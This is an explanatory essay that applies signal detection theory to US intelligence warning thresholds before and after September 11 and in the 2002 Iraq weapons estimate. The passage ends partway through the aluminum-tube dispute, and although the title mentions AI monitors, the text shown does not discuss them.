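# Warning Thresholds after September 11 and the Iraq Weapons Estimate, and Whether AI Monitors Would Swing the Same Way

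## How does a warning threshold differ from skill at telling threats from noise?

The attacks of September 11, 2001 and the Iraq weapons estimate of October 2002 are the two best-known failures of US intelligence in this century. Members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners, flew three of them into buildings and killed nearly 3,000 people, and the agencies responsible for warning of such attacks had not stopped them. A year later the same agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their formally coordinated joint judgment, which stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The Bush administration used such assessments to justify the invasion of March 2003. Both the weapons assessment and the nuclear one turned out to be wrong (McKee 2008, *The Organizational Design of Intelligence Failures*).

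The agencies first failed to warn of a real threat, then warned of one that did not exist. Some psychologists suspect that the two errors are connected. In their view, the agencies became no worse at telling threats from harmless activity, but began to raise the alarm on weaker evidence after they were blamed for September 11. Signal detection theory distinguishes between this skill and the amount of evidence required for a warning, which people often conflate when they call intelligence "good" or "bad". The theory grew out of the wartime problem of spotting aircraft on radar. Psychologists adopted it in the 1950s, and medical researchers did so later.

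### Four outcomes and two curves

Imagine a watcher who examines cases one after another and must decide each time whether to raise an alarm. A case that really contains what the watcher looks for is a signal. Everything else is noise, however much it may resemble a signal. An alarm for a signal is a hit, and silence in the face of one is a miss. An alarm for noise is a false alarm, and silence there is a correct rejection. Two numbers describe the whole record: the hit rate, which is the share of signals that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of noise cases that do. (The false-alarm rate is not the share of alarms that prove false. That figure can be far higher, for reasons that will appear shortly.)

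Errors happen because the evidence is ambiguous. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, use the example of glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure inside the eye. In their simplified version, healthy eyes give readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading of 25 can come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 or above has chosen a threshold. Lowering it to 20 will catch more disease but also misdiagnose more healthy people, and no threshold avoids both errors, because the readings overlap. The same logic applies to an intelligence agency, although its scale is an abstraction, the combined weight of intercepts, informants' reports, satellite photographs and any other evidence.

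A graph of how often each strength of evidence occurs has one hump for noise cases and another, further to the right, for signals. The standard version of the theory assumes that both are normal (bell-shaped) curves of equal width. Discrimination, written d′ and read "d prime", is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, the usual unit of a bell curve's width. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the watcher can only guess. The curves overlap less as d′ increases.

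Nobody can look at these curves directly, but the two rates suffice to reconstruct them. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(6.7%) is about −1.5. The response bias, c, measures how far the threshold is from the midpoint between the two peaks. A watcher with a positive c wants strong evidence before sounding an alarm, while one with a negative c will sound it on weak evidence. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meanings of positive and negative values.

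Suppose a watcher with d′ = 1.5 examines 1,000 cases, 10 of which are real threats, and lowers the threshold by one standard deviation.

| | Threshold 1.5 above the noise average | Threshold 0.5 above the noise average |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 50% | 84% |
| False-alarm rate | 6.7% | 31% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Alarms for the 10 real threats | 5 | about 8 |
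| Alarms for the 990 harmless cases | about 66 | about 305 |

With the lower threshold, the watcher catches three more threats but raises about 240 more false alarms, and the share of alarms that are real falls from 7% to less than 3%. Its skill at telling threats from noise has not changed, since d′ is the same. It would be a mistake to conclude from the extra threats caught that the watcher had become sharper, or from the false alarms that it had become incompetent.

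The poor yield of alarms comes mostly from the base rate, the share of examined cases that are real threats. When threats are rare, most alarms from even an excellent detector are false. If 2% of a firm's employees use drugs, a test that catches 95% of users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else will flag 68 people in every thousand, and only 19 of them will be users. This example comes from Gary McClelland's *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (2011), a chapter written for the intelligence agencies. He recommends signal detection theory partly as a way to make policymakers understand that a system that looks for terrorists must produce many false alarms for each correct one.

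The pairs of hit rate and false-alarm rate that a watcher with a given level of skill can achieve form a curve, called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. With false alarms on the horizontal axis and hits on the vertical axis, it rises from the bottom left corner, where the watcher never raises an alarm, and bends over to the top right, where the watcher always does. Changing the threshold moves the watcher along the curve. Reaching a higher curve requires better evidence or better use of it.

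This gives a test for whether two records differ in skill or only in threshold. Swets and colleagues describe a strict way of reading mammograms that finds 80% of cancers and gives false alarms for 20% of healthy women, and a lenient way that finds 95% and gives false alarms for 50%. They leave the reader to work out whether the two are equally accurate. The formula gives a d′ of 1.68 for the strict reading and 1.64 for the lenient one, so both lie on practically the same curve. The difference is in c, which falls from 0 to about −0.8.

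Mistaking a threshold problem for a skill problem, or the reverse, wastes effort. Factory inspectors, for instance, tend to catch fewer faulty items as their shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a drift in response bias (how readily inspectors call an item faulty), so remedies for failing perception would not work. An intelligence service makes the same kind of mistake if it adds satellites to fix a threshold problem, or tells its analysts to be bolder when they lack good evidence.

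The formula for d′ measures skill alone only if the two bell curves have equal width. If evidence about real threats varies more than evidence about harmless cases, the calculated d′ will change even when only the threshold has moved, and a single pair of rates is not enough to detect this. This matters for any claim that an agency's skill "stayed the same".

### Where the threshold ought to stand

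A low threshold is not a fault, and neither is a high one. The right place depends on how common threats are and on what each kind of error costs, and the theory makes the dependence exact. For any strength of evidence, the likelihood ratio is the number of times more often it comes from signals than from noise, which is the height of the signal curve at that point divided by the height of the noise curve. A watcher who wants the lowest total cost over many cases should raise the alarm whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds

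[(1 − base rate) / base rate] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* derives the rule from the expected value of each response, weighting each error by the difference in value between being right and being wrong on that kind of case. How common a threat is and how much each error matters often favor different thresholds. Bombs in luggage are extremely rare, which favors a high threshold, but missing one is catastrophic, which favors a low one. Landy describes this conflict for airport screeners, and an agency looking for terrorist plots faces the same one.

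The watcher in the table faces one real threat per hundred cases, so the first factor is 99. If a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, the best threshold would be 3.8 standard deviations above the noise average, and the watcher would catch about one threat in a hundred and otherwise keep quiet. Nobody wants such a warning service, because nobody thinks the two errors are equally bad. The table's stricter threshold, 1.5, is best if a miss is about 32 times as bad as a false alarm, and the more lenient one, 0.5, is best if a miss is about 144 times as bad.

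The same arithmetic shows how far a threshold should move after an error. To justify the drop from 1.5 to 0.5, the right-hand side of the rule must shrink by a factor of about 4.5. A miss would warrant the move if it revealed that a missed threat is 4.5 times as harmful as the watcher had supposed, that real threats make up about 4.3% of cases rather than 1%, or some mixture of the two. Moving the threshold further than the new information about base rates and the harm from errors can justify is an overcorrection.

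A single miss is not new information to a watcher at the stricter threshold, who already expects and accepts missing half of all threats. But the case also adds to the record, which can change the estimated base rate. Suppose the estimate of one threat per hundred rests on a thousand past cases, ten of them real, and an eleventh now comes to light. The base rate rises to 1.1%, and the best threshold drops by about 0.06 of a standard deviation, too little to notice. If the estimate rested on only a hundred cases with a single threat among them, a second would double it, and the best threshold would drop by almost half a standard deviation. One shocking event can therefore warrant a large move where experience is thin. Experience of mass-casualty terrorist attacks on American soil was arguably thin in 2001, and September 11 also changed how much harm officials thought a miss could do. It was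 surely right to lower the threshold for terrorist plots somewhat. The argument is over how much, and over whether the lesson carried over to other subjects, such as the weapons of a hostile state.

People who judge a watcher after the fact seldom do this calculation. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers (2011) list the habits of mind that get in the way. Two of these are hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one saw it coming, and outcome bias, the tendency to grade a decision by how it turned out. Both make a miss look like negligence even when the watcher's threshold was sensible.

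The rule can also be stated as a probability. The stricter threshold in the table means raising an alarm at a 3% chance that the threat is real, and the more lenient one at a 0.7% chance. In their companion chapter, *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (2011), Tetlock and Mellers mention the stance that Vice President Dick Cheney allegedly took before the invasion of Iraq, that even a 1% chance of a nuclear weapon reaching terrorists was too much. Under the rule, that threshold suits someone who considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm. It concerns how to act on a small chance, and gives an analyst no reason to report the chance as larger than it is. By tradition, elected officials decide how bad each kind of error is, and the agencies estimate the probability. If the threshold shifts inside the agencies, these two jobs can be mixed without anyone having decided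 that they should be.

### The claim about September 11 and Iraq

McClelland's chapter links the two failures most directly. He writes that it is "not unreasonable to speculate" that a highly publicized mistake of one kind moves an agency's threshold to make that mistake less likely, which makes the opposite mistake more likely. He then offers the miss of September 11 and the false alarm over Iraq as "an obvious example". People who repeat the claim tend to remember the second phrase, but the first marks the general proposition as speculation.

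His other example is naval. On May 17, 1987 an Iraqi fighter fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The crew had tracked the aircraft without judging it hostile, and 37 sailors died. On July 3, 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland thinks it likely that the attack on the Stark had made commanders in the Gulf readier to shoot. In support of the mechanism he cites experiments in which people moved their thresholds when the payoffs for each error changed, though in the laboratory the typical move is smaller than the best one, as Landy reports. (McClelland also uses "cautious" for a watcher who over-warns, the reverse of the usual sense, which can confuse anyone who reads him alongside other work on response bias.)

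Tetlock and Mellers describe a longer pattern, which they call the beta-shift cycle. Critics attacked the agencies for failing to connect the dots before September 11, and then for connecting too many over Iraq. Tetlock and Mellers compare the agencies to the ball in a game of "accountability ping-pong". An agency criticized for a miss lowers its threshold for warnings, which produces false alarms. To shed the resulting reputation for crying wolf, it raises the threshold again and accepts the risk of another miss. The cycle is named after β, an older measure of response bias equal to the likelihood ratio at the threshold. For the watcher in the table, β falls from 3.1 to 0.7. Many researchers now prefer c because β also changes when skill does. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), which contains the chapters by McClelland and by Tetlock and Mellers, sums up the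 agencies' rule of conduct as "don't make the last mistake".

Tetlock and Mellers consider the cycle a waste because nothing in it raises d′. The companion chapter describes three hypothetical analysts who are equally good at telling which countries are secretly building nuclear weapons. One will put up with many misses to avoid a single false alarm, one weighs the errors equally, and one will put up with many false alarms to avoid a single miss. Pressure from above can turn any of them into any other, but it changes only the mix of errors unless it also changes what information they get or how they handle it. Tetlock and Mellers want agencies to keep score of their forecasts instead. They acknowledge how little anyone knows at present, calling the accuracy curves they draw for the agencies "purely speculative" apart from the line for pure guessing.

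The two failures do not by themselves show that the threshold moved. A watcher with a fixed threshold will often miss a threat and later raise a false alarm. At the stricter setting in the table, with nothing changing from one case to the next, the watcher misses five threats in a thousand cases and raises 66 false alarms. Anyone could pick one of the misses and a later false alarm and tell a story of overreaction. The same doubt applies to the Stark and the Vincennes. McClelland himself gives grounds for it in the pages before he makes the claim. He warns that a few spectacular events are a poor basis for judging forecasters, because they are mostly failures and because nobody credits an agency for the many countries it rightly did not accuse of having such weapons.

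Judging whether a group of men is about to hijack aircraft also takes different evidence from judging whether a government holds stocks of nerve agent, and the base rates differ. McClelland says that different parts of the intelligence community may get different feedback and so move in different directions. He thinks that terrorism analysts learned to fear misses, and learned it again after a man tried to blow up a transatlantic flight on Christmas Day 2009, while those who warn about weapons programs learned from Iraq to fear false alarms. That is plausible, but it weakens his obvious example, in which September 11 explains the Iraq estimate. If thresholds follow the blame that falls on each office, a miss by the people who track terrorists need not have moved the people who track weapons. The fear of a miss would have had to spread from one group to the other within thirteen months, and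 the record of what the agencies said about Iraq before and after the attacks should show it.

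## What was missed before September 11, and how did warning change afterwards?

The agencies raised the alarm about al-Qaeda many times in 2001. Between January 20 and September 10, the President's Daily Brief, the president's morning intelligence summary, included more than 40 items on Osama bin Laden. In late June the agencies circulated an advisory that put a high probability on "spectacular" attacks in the near future. *The System Was Blinking Red*, the chapter on that summer in the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, takes its title from a remark by George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, who thought that by late July things could hardly get worse. September 11 was still a miss, because nobody warned of that attack. The kind of miss matters here because a lower warning threshold fixes only one kind.

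### Loud abroad, quiet at home

The alarm led to action overseas. On June 21 the US command for the Middle East put its troops in six countries on the highest state of protection. The Fifth Fleet left port in Bahrain, the State Department closed its embassy in Yemen, and the CIA pushed foreign intelligence services to break up al-Qaeda cells, in an effort that involved 20 countries.

Domestic agencies did very little that summer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a few security directives, but none tightened security at airport checkpoints or on board planes. The FBI told police forces on July 2 that it had no credible information about an attack in the country, though it could not rule one out. When the CIA briefed domestic agencies on July 5, several officials understood that they could tell their superiors but could not send advisories to their field offices. The 9/11 Commission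 concluded that the foreign agencies were watching for attacks abroad, the domestic ones were waiting for evidence of cells at home, and nobody was looking for foreigners who would enter the country to attack it.

In effect, the government had a much higher threshold for threats at home than for threats abroad. The difference had some justification. Al-Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans by then, and a low base rate favors a high threshold. Most reports that named a target named one overseas, so officials assumed that the vaguer reports were about overseas targets too. Officials had a weaker grasp of how much harm a missed attack could do. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House and was more worried than almost anyone, wrote to the national security adviser a week before the attacks and asked her to imagine the day after one. Even he imagined hundreds of dead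 and not thousands, as the 9/11 Commission notes in its chapter *Foresight-and Hindsight*.

President Bush had asked his briefers several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. The CIA responded with an item in his daily brief of August 6, "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", the 36th on bin Laden or al-Qaeda that year and the first about an attack at home. Most of it was history: bin Laden's wish since 1997 to strike in America, the failed plot to bomb the Los Angeles airport at the millennium, and an uncorroborated 1998 report of a plan to hijack an aircraft and trade it for a prisoner. The newer material included about 70 FBI investigations, a telephoned threat from May, and suspicious activity "consistent with preparations for hijackings", including surveillance of federal buildings in New York. *Spying Blind* (Zegart, 2007), a study of why the CIA and FBI adapted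 so slowly to terrorism, reports that the surveillance was a false alarm and that the men were Yemeni tourists taking photographs.

Two of the CIA analysts who worked on the item wanted to convey that the danger was current and serious. Bush told the commissioners that he took it as historical, and no meeting of the National Security Council followed. The two sides could both have been sincere, because the text gave no date, method or target for an attack and no estimate of how likely one was.

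By then the general alarm had started to look false. Officials had braced for a Fourth of July attack, but none came. In mid-July sources reported that bin Laden had postponed his plans. On July 27 Clarke told the White House that the surge of reports about an imminent attack had stopped, though he urged it to stay alert. The deputy secretary of defense wondered whether the threats were a trick to study American reactions.

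Something similar had happened eighteen months earlier. In December 1999, after Jordan arrested a group of al-Qaeda men and a customs agent caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border, threat information reached local police and airport managers who had never seen any before. The new year came without an attack and the government relaxed. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit conceded that his exhausted staff may have eased off in January 2000, the month the agency lost track of two future hijackers in Bangkok. Nobody had blamed the agencies for a false alarm, so a threshold can evidently also rise because people are tired and nothing has happened.

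### Three leads that nobody put together

In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to headquarters and to colleagues in New York that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. He had noticed that many people of interest to investigators were attending such schools in Arizona. He asked headquarters to list the schools, contact them, discuss the theory with other agencies and seek visa data on applicants. The managers to whom he addressed the memo did not see it until after the attacks. He feared a bomb on an airliner, and the 9/11 Commission does not believe that prompt action on his advice would have uncovered the plot.

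On August 15 the FBI's Minneapolis office opened an investigation of Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who knew little about flying and had enrolled for training on a Boeing 747 simulator. He had $32,000 in the bank and could not plausibly explain where it came from. The case agent thought he was an extremist preparing some act connected with the flight training, and immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. To search his laptop, Minneapolis sought a foreign-intelligence warrant, which required probable cause that he was the agent of a foreign power. The French linked him to a rebel leader in Chechnya, but FBI headquarters judged this insufficient. An official there complained that Minneapolis was trying to get people "spun up". The Minneapolis supervisor replied that this was his aim, because he wanted to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center.

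The third lead was the oldest. The CIA had watched Khalid al-Mihdhar at a meeting of al-Qaeda operatives in Malaysia in January 2000 and knew that he held an American visa. In March it received a cable reporting that his companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The agency put neither man on the State Department's watchlist. On August 21, 2001, an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA, who was rereading the files in her free time, understood what the cables meant. Both men were added to the list three days later, but they were already in the country. The FBI marked the search for Mihdhar "routine", which allowed thirty days, and assigned it to an agent who had never handled a terrorism lead. He asked the Los Angeles office for help on September 11.

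Of these, only the Moussaoui case looks much like a threshold problem. The FBI's Minneapolis office and its headquarters had the same evidence and disagreed about how much was enough, a standard partly set by law. Even there, better evidence was within reach. Ressam, who was cooperating with investigators, later recognized Moussaoui from the Afghan training camps, and the British obtained intelligence on September 13 that he had attended one. The commissioners think either fact would have ended the argument in August.

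In the case of the two hijackers, nobody weighed the full evidence and found it too weak, because nobody had it all. On June 11 a CIA analyst who knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles sat in a New York office with FBI agents who were investigating the bombing of the destroyer Cole. He did not mention either. He said later that he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. An FBI analyst at the same meeting held intercepts that would have interested the agents greatly, and believed that legal restrictions forbade her to share them. (The two agencies still dispute what the CIA passed on about the Malaysian meeting, writes a former CIA officer, Petersen (2017), in *Reflections on Readings on 9/11, Iraq WMD, and Detention and Interrogation Program*.)

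Signal detection theory can be used to estimate how much detection suffers when offices don't share evidence. Suppose that four offices each hold one piece of evidence, that the pieces are independent and equally telling, and that each alone gives a d′ of 0.75. An analyst who combines them has a d′ of 1.5, because discrimination grows with the square root of the number of independent pieces. If the analyst and a single office both accept false alarms on 6.7% of harmless cases, the analyst catches half the threats and the office catches 23%. The office can also catch half, but only by raising false alarms on 23% of harmless cases. Lowering every office's threshold can therefore make up for unshared evidence only by adding many false alarms.

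Agencies also need to know what would count as evidence. After Pearl Harbor, the intelligence agencies had developed a method against surprise attack. They would imagine how an enemy might strike, list the telltale signs, collect intelligence on them, and build defenses. The 9/11 Commission found that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not done this for aircraft used as weapons. If it had, the analysts would quickly have seen that the terrorists' scarcest resource was a man who could fly a large jet and was willing to die, and they would have listed flight training as a sign. Tenet heard about Moussaoui on August 23 in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but he took it for an FBI matter and did not connect it with anything else. The acting director of the FBI learned on September 11 both that his bureau had arrested Moussaoui and that it was looking for the other two men.

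Zegart attributes the failure to how the agencies worked. On the day of the attacks, five analysts at the Counterterrorist Center were assigned to bin Laden, and 6% of the FBI's staff worked on counterterrorism. Unclassified studies published between 1991 and 2001 had made 340 recommendations for reforming the intelligence agencies, which carried out 35 of them. This account mostly describes poor discrimination between real threats and false ones, since an organization that cannot find or combine its own information gains little from lowering its threshold for warning.

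It is uncertain whether better work by the agencies would have stopped the attacks. The commissioners doubt that watchlisting Mihdhar and Hazmi could by itself have prevented them, since neither man was a pilot and al-Qaeda had replaced others who failed to enter the country. They think detaining the two might have derailed the plan, but Tenet believed it would only have delayed the attacks.

### The plots that did not exist

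This whole account relies on evidence chosen in hindsight. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis (2010) argues that "connect the dots" misdescribes the problem, because an agency has countless dots and can connect them in many ways. A few Arab men attending flying schools with no obvious job prospects look alarming now. If the attackers had used trucks loaded with chemicals, he writes, people would be lamenting neglected reports about Arabs at truck-driving schools, which he is sure would turn up in the files.

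Jervis, a political scientist who had studied intelligence failures for the CIA, did not look for them, so his example is a conjecture, but the commissioners' own narrative supports it fairly well. In March 2001 Clarke warned that terrorists might drive a truck bomb down Pennsylvania Avenue and destroy the West Wing. Other reports that spring concerned hostages, a cell in Canada, an embassy, targets in Israel, and attacks on London, Boston and New York. Clarke told the 9/11 Commission that a warning of suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among tens of thousands of warnings, probably hundreds of thousands. In 1998 a source had in fact reported a plan to fly an aircraft full of explosives into an American city. In 1999 the FAA's analysts considered a suicide hijacking and judged it unlikely, because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners.

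The argument is strong for the Phoenix memo, which was a hunch about a category of people. It is weaker for Moussaoui, who was already in custody and whose investigator had guessed roughly right. It is weaker still for Mihdhar, because the CIA itself had followed him to an al-Qaeda meeting, and it is implausible that the files held hundreds of men like him. A fair test would be to have an analyst rank the leads in the files of August 2001 without knowing the outcome, then count how many others ranked as high as these. No inquiry seems to have done that.

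The political scientist Richard Betts, a well-known pessimist about such failures, pairs September 11 with Iraq's missing weapons in *Two Faces of Intelligence Failure* (2007). According to a review of his book *Enemies of Intelligence* in The American Interest (2007), he holds that failures are inevitable, that every reform has drawbacks, and that the changes that are easy to make help only a little. Inquiries study a handful of disasters and assume that if the agencies did one thing and failed, the opposite would have succeeded. Betts also distinguishes the normal theory that experts hold about an adversary, which is right most of the time, from the exceptional thinking that would have caught the rare departure. Jervis adds that analysts who become more imaginative in general will catch some of the exceptions but get many ordinary cases wrong.

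Betts remarks that even the best intelligence systems will have big failures. Zegart quotes him and replies that the American system was nowhere near the best. The evidence of the leads supports her, so Betts's point does not excuse the failures of 2001. The threshold for threats at home was high, and a somewhat lower one would probably have put more than one novice agent on the search for Mihdhar. But most of the failures occurred because information did not reach the people who needed it, and for those a lower threshold alone would only have produced more memos that managers didn't read.

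### What changed after the attacks

After the attacks, officials began to pool information and, at the same time, to pass on and pursue reports they would earlier have dropped. The CIA and FBI soon started compiling the threat matrix, a daily list of reported threats for the president. It was classified, so its volume is known mainly from the accounts of people who read it. Jack Goldsmith, who ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in 2003 and 2004, wrote in his memoir *The Terror Presidency* that reading such reports day after day left officials in constant fear of the next attack, even though many of the threats came to nothing.

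People who read intelligence can also have their own thresholds. The best-known is the 1% rule attributed to Vice President Cheney. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Cheney heard in November 2001 that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met bin Laden. He said that if there was even a 1% chance they were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as though it were certain, and he explicitly separated this rule from analysis.

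The rule prescribes the same response to a 1% chance as to a certainty, but the harm done by a false alarm depends on the response. Sending Tenet to Islamabad to ask about the scientists, as the White House did, does little harm if the alarm is false, so it makes sense on a 1% chance. Invading a country on a 1% chance would be a mistake 99 times in 100, and each mistake would do enormous harm.

If policymakers want to hear of every 1% threat, analysts have to report everything that reaches 1%, so their threshold for reporting falls even if their estimates stay honest. Jervis rejects the solution of having analysts give their best assessment and leave the response to policymakers. He thinks it puts too much of the burden on policymakers and relieves the agencies of the duty to give only sensible warnings.

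In March 2002 the White House also introduced a public, color-coded scale of five threat levels, from green to red. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle one, in the system's nine years. The government raised it to orange for the whole country five times between September 2002 and December 2003, and after that only for particular sectors, such as financial buildings in 2004. No major attack at home followed any of the five national alerts. That does not prove that all five were false, because extra security may deter attackers, and in June 2001 there had been signs that it was delaying al-Qaeda. But at least part of the alarm of December 2003 was spurious. *The New York Times* reported in 2011 that the government had turned back transatlantic flights because of a contractor's false claim that his software could find coded messages in Al Jazeera's broadcasts.

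The FBI's figures are more reliable because the Justice Department's inspector general audited them. After 2001 the bureau's policy was to follow up every terrorism lead. The inspector general reported in November 2008 that the FBI had logged about 108,000 threats, suspicious incidents and watchlist encounters between July 2004 and November 2007, and that the overwhelming majority had no connection with terrorism. In the fifteen months from October 2006, leads produced a little over 600 criminal and terrorism investigations. If leads arrived at an even rate, about 2,600 a month produced 40 investigations, or 1.5%, and most investigations do not uncover a plot.

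Reports of suspicious activity from local police did no better. In 2012 a Senate subcommittee examined the fusion centers, offices where state and federal officials pool such reports. The Department of Homeland Security had published 386 unclassified reports from the centers over thirteen months. Of these, 94 had some connection with terrorism, and the investigators found none that had uncovered a threat.

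Watchlists grew fastest after the attacks. On September 11, 2001, the government's no-fly list had 12 names. Officials later merged agencies' lists into one, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted about 158,000 records on it in June 2004 and 755,000 in May 2007. One person can have several records, under different spellings or aliases. By May 2007, police and border officers had encountered people on the list about 53,000 times, and most often the officers questioned them and let them go.

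The larger list still included people who should not have been on it and left out others who should. In 2009 the Justice Department's inspector general found that 35% of some 68,000 entries he examined were based on FBI cases that were closed or no longer classified as terrorism. In a separate sample of terrorism investigations, the FBI had failed to list a suspect in 15%. A lower threshold should at least have reduced the misses, so the large number of both errors suggests trouble with telling who was a threat, or simply with paperwork.

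Later that year the list failed in much the same way as in 2001. On Christmas Day a Nigerian, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, tried to blow up an airliner flying from Amsterdam to Detroit with explosives hidden in his underwear. His father had gone to the American embassy in Nigeria in November to warn of his son's extremism, and the agencies also had reports that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was preparing a Nigerian for an attack. Abdulmutallab's name was in the government's large database of people with possible links to terrorism, but officials had judged the evidence insufficient to add him to the list that border and airline officers used.

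The White House review concluded that the agencies had held enough information but had failed to put it together. One of the remedies nonetheless lowered the threshold for the watchlist. The head of the Terrorist Screening Center told *The Washington Post* in December 2010 that, under guidance adopted that year, a single credible source could be enough to add a person. The no-fly list grew from fewer than 4,000 names at the time of the Christmas attempt to about 21,000 by early 2012. The new guidance is the clearest case of the shift that McClelland suspected among terrorism analysts after the attempt, because it changed the rule itself, so that a tip that had not been enough in November 2009 would have been enough a year later.

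### More alarms from the same threshold

The other counts are harder to interpret because the agencies were also looking at far more cases. The watcher in the previous section's example raises about 71 alarms per thousand cases at the stricter threshold and about 313 at the more lenient one. It would also raise about 313 at the stricter threshold if it examined 4,400 cases. Money, staff and surveillance for counterterrorism all grew enormously after 2001, and the government asked the public to report anything suspicious, so some of the increase in alarms must have come from examining more cases.

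A fall in the share of alarms that prove real does not distinguish the two explanations, because a lower threshold and wider collection can both cause it. If the extra 3,400 cases contain no real threats, which is plausible for tips from nervous travelers, the share falls from 7% to under 2% with no change in the threshold. Measuring a threshold requires knowing how many cases of each strength the watcher saw and let pass, but agencies keep poor records of these. Jervis notes that post-mortems also almost always neglect false alarms, although these are failures too.

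Written rules avoid this problem because they set how much evidence is enough, regardless of how much comes in. Besides the watchlist guidance of 2010, there is the FBI's operating manual of December 2008, which put a lower threshold in writing by allowing agents to open an "assessment" of a person or group without any particular factual grounds for suspicion. In the next four months, according to bureau data that *The New York Times* obtained, agents opened 11,667 assessments and completed 8,605, of which 427, or about 5%, led to fuller investigations.

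Policy on information sharing also swung, and that affects discrimination as much as the threshold. After the CIA discovered in 1994 that its officer Aldrich Ames was spying for Moscow, overseers urged the agencies to restrict who could see reports on secret operations. After September 11 the chief recommendation was to share more, as Betts recalls of both episodes in the book reviewed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Enemies of Intelligence*. Jervis predicted that a future panel would blame a security disaster on information being too widely available. In 2010, the year his book appeared, an army analyst now known as Chelsea Manning copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables from a shared government network and gave them to WikiLeaks.

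## What did the agencies say about Iraq's weapons, and how did it change between 2000 and 2002?

The agencies' judgments on Iraq's weapons became more alarming between 2000 and 2002. In December 2000 they completed a joint assessment titled *Iraq: Steadily Pursuing WMD Capabilities* (WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction). They produced nothing as thorough on the subject until October 1, 2002, when they approved the NIE, the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002). If the fear of another miss spread from the analysts who tracked terrorists to those who tracked weapons, the judgments should have become more alarming after September 2001 without much better evidence. But some of the change began before September 11, and most of it was based on new reports, though nearly all of those reports were later discredited.

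The WMD Commission, a presidential panel, gives the fullest comparison in *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its March 2005 report. The commission quotes only the nuclear judgment from the December 2000 assessment. The nearest equivalent for biological weapons is a special report from the same month, and for the chemical stockpile, a 1999 figure. The table also includes an intermediate paper, the CIA's *The Iraqi Threat* (2001), dated three months after the September 11 attacks.

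| | Around the end of 2000 | CIA, December 2001 | NIE, October 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | No major steps toward rebuilding the program | Iraq is trying to "jump-start" uranium enrichment | Iraq is rebuilding the program and will probably have a weapon this decade (moderate confidence) |
| Biological | One source suggests that Iraq has made agents; the agencies "cannot confirm" it | Active program; "credible, but unconfirmed" reports of mobile laboratories | Iraq has biological weapons and mobile plants, and most of the program is larger than before the 1991 Gulf War (high confidence) |
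| Chemical | 10 to 100 metric tons in stock; no evidence of large-scale production | Iraq has rebuilt the capacity to produce "if agent production is ordered" | Production has resumed; at least 100 and possibly 500 metric tons in stock, much of it new (high confidence) |
| Drones | Meant to deliver biological or chemical agents | Iraq could fit them with sprayers | "Probably" meant for biological agents; a possible threat to the United States itself |
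| Missiles | Iraq is developing missiles that can exceed the UN limit of 150 km | Iraq is close to deploying two types | Iraq is deploying both (high confidence) and has kept up to a few dozen older Scuds |

Around the end of 2000, the CIA said publicly that it had no direct evidence that Iraq had rebuilt its weapons programs since American planes bombed its facilities in December 1998, but that Iraq's past behavior made this likely, as NBC News reported in *No 'direct evidence' of Iraq weapons*. By August 2002, the agency's language was stronger. The first item in the CIA's *Iraq Papers for the Principals Committee* (2002), a packet for the president's most senior security advisers, was titled "Iraq: Expanding WMD Capabilities Pose Growing Threat". Nobody in Congress had yet asked for a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE).

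### The tubes and the uranium

One way to make bomb-grade uranium is to spin uranium gas in thousands of high-speed cylinders called centrifuges. In March 2001, intelligence reports indicated that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a strong aluminum alloy, 7075-T6. American analysts had samples to examine after a shipment was seized overseas.

The CIA's analysts concluded that the tubes were most likely centrifuge rotors. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which employs the government's experts on conventional weapons, thought it very unlikely that Iraq wanted them for rockets, which made the CIA more confident. Analysts at the Department of Energy, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, thought instead that the tubes were poorly suited to a centrifuge and were more likely meant for the Nasser 81, an 81-millimeter Iraqi artillery rocket. The International Atomic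 Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors had worked in Iraq until 1998, agreed with the Department of Energy.

All the agencies agreed that the tubes *could* be used in a centrifuge, and the CIA emphasized this agreement when it told policymakers about the dispute. But the agreement did very little to settle whether Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges or rockets. The strength of the tubes as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a country building centrifuges would order such tubes than a country building rockets would.

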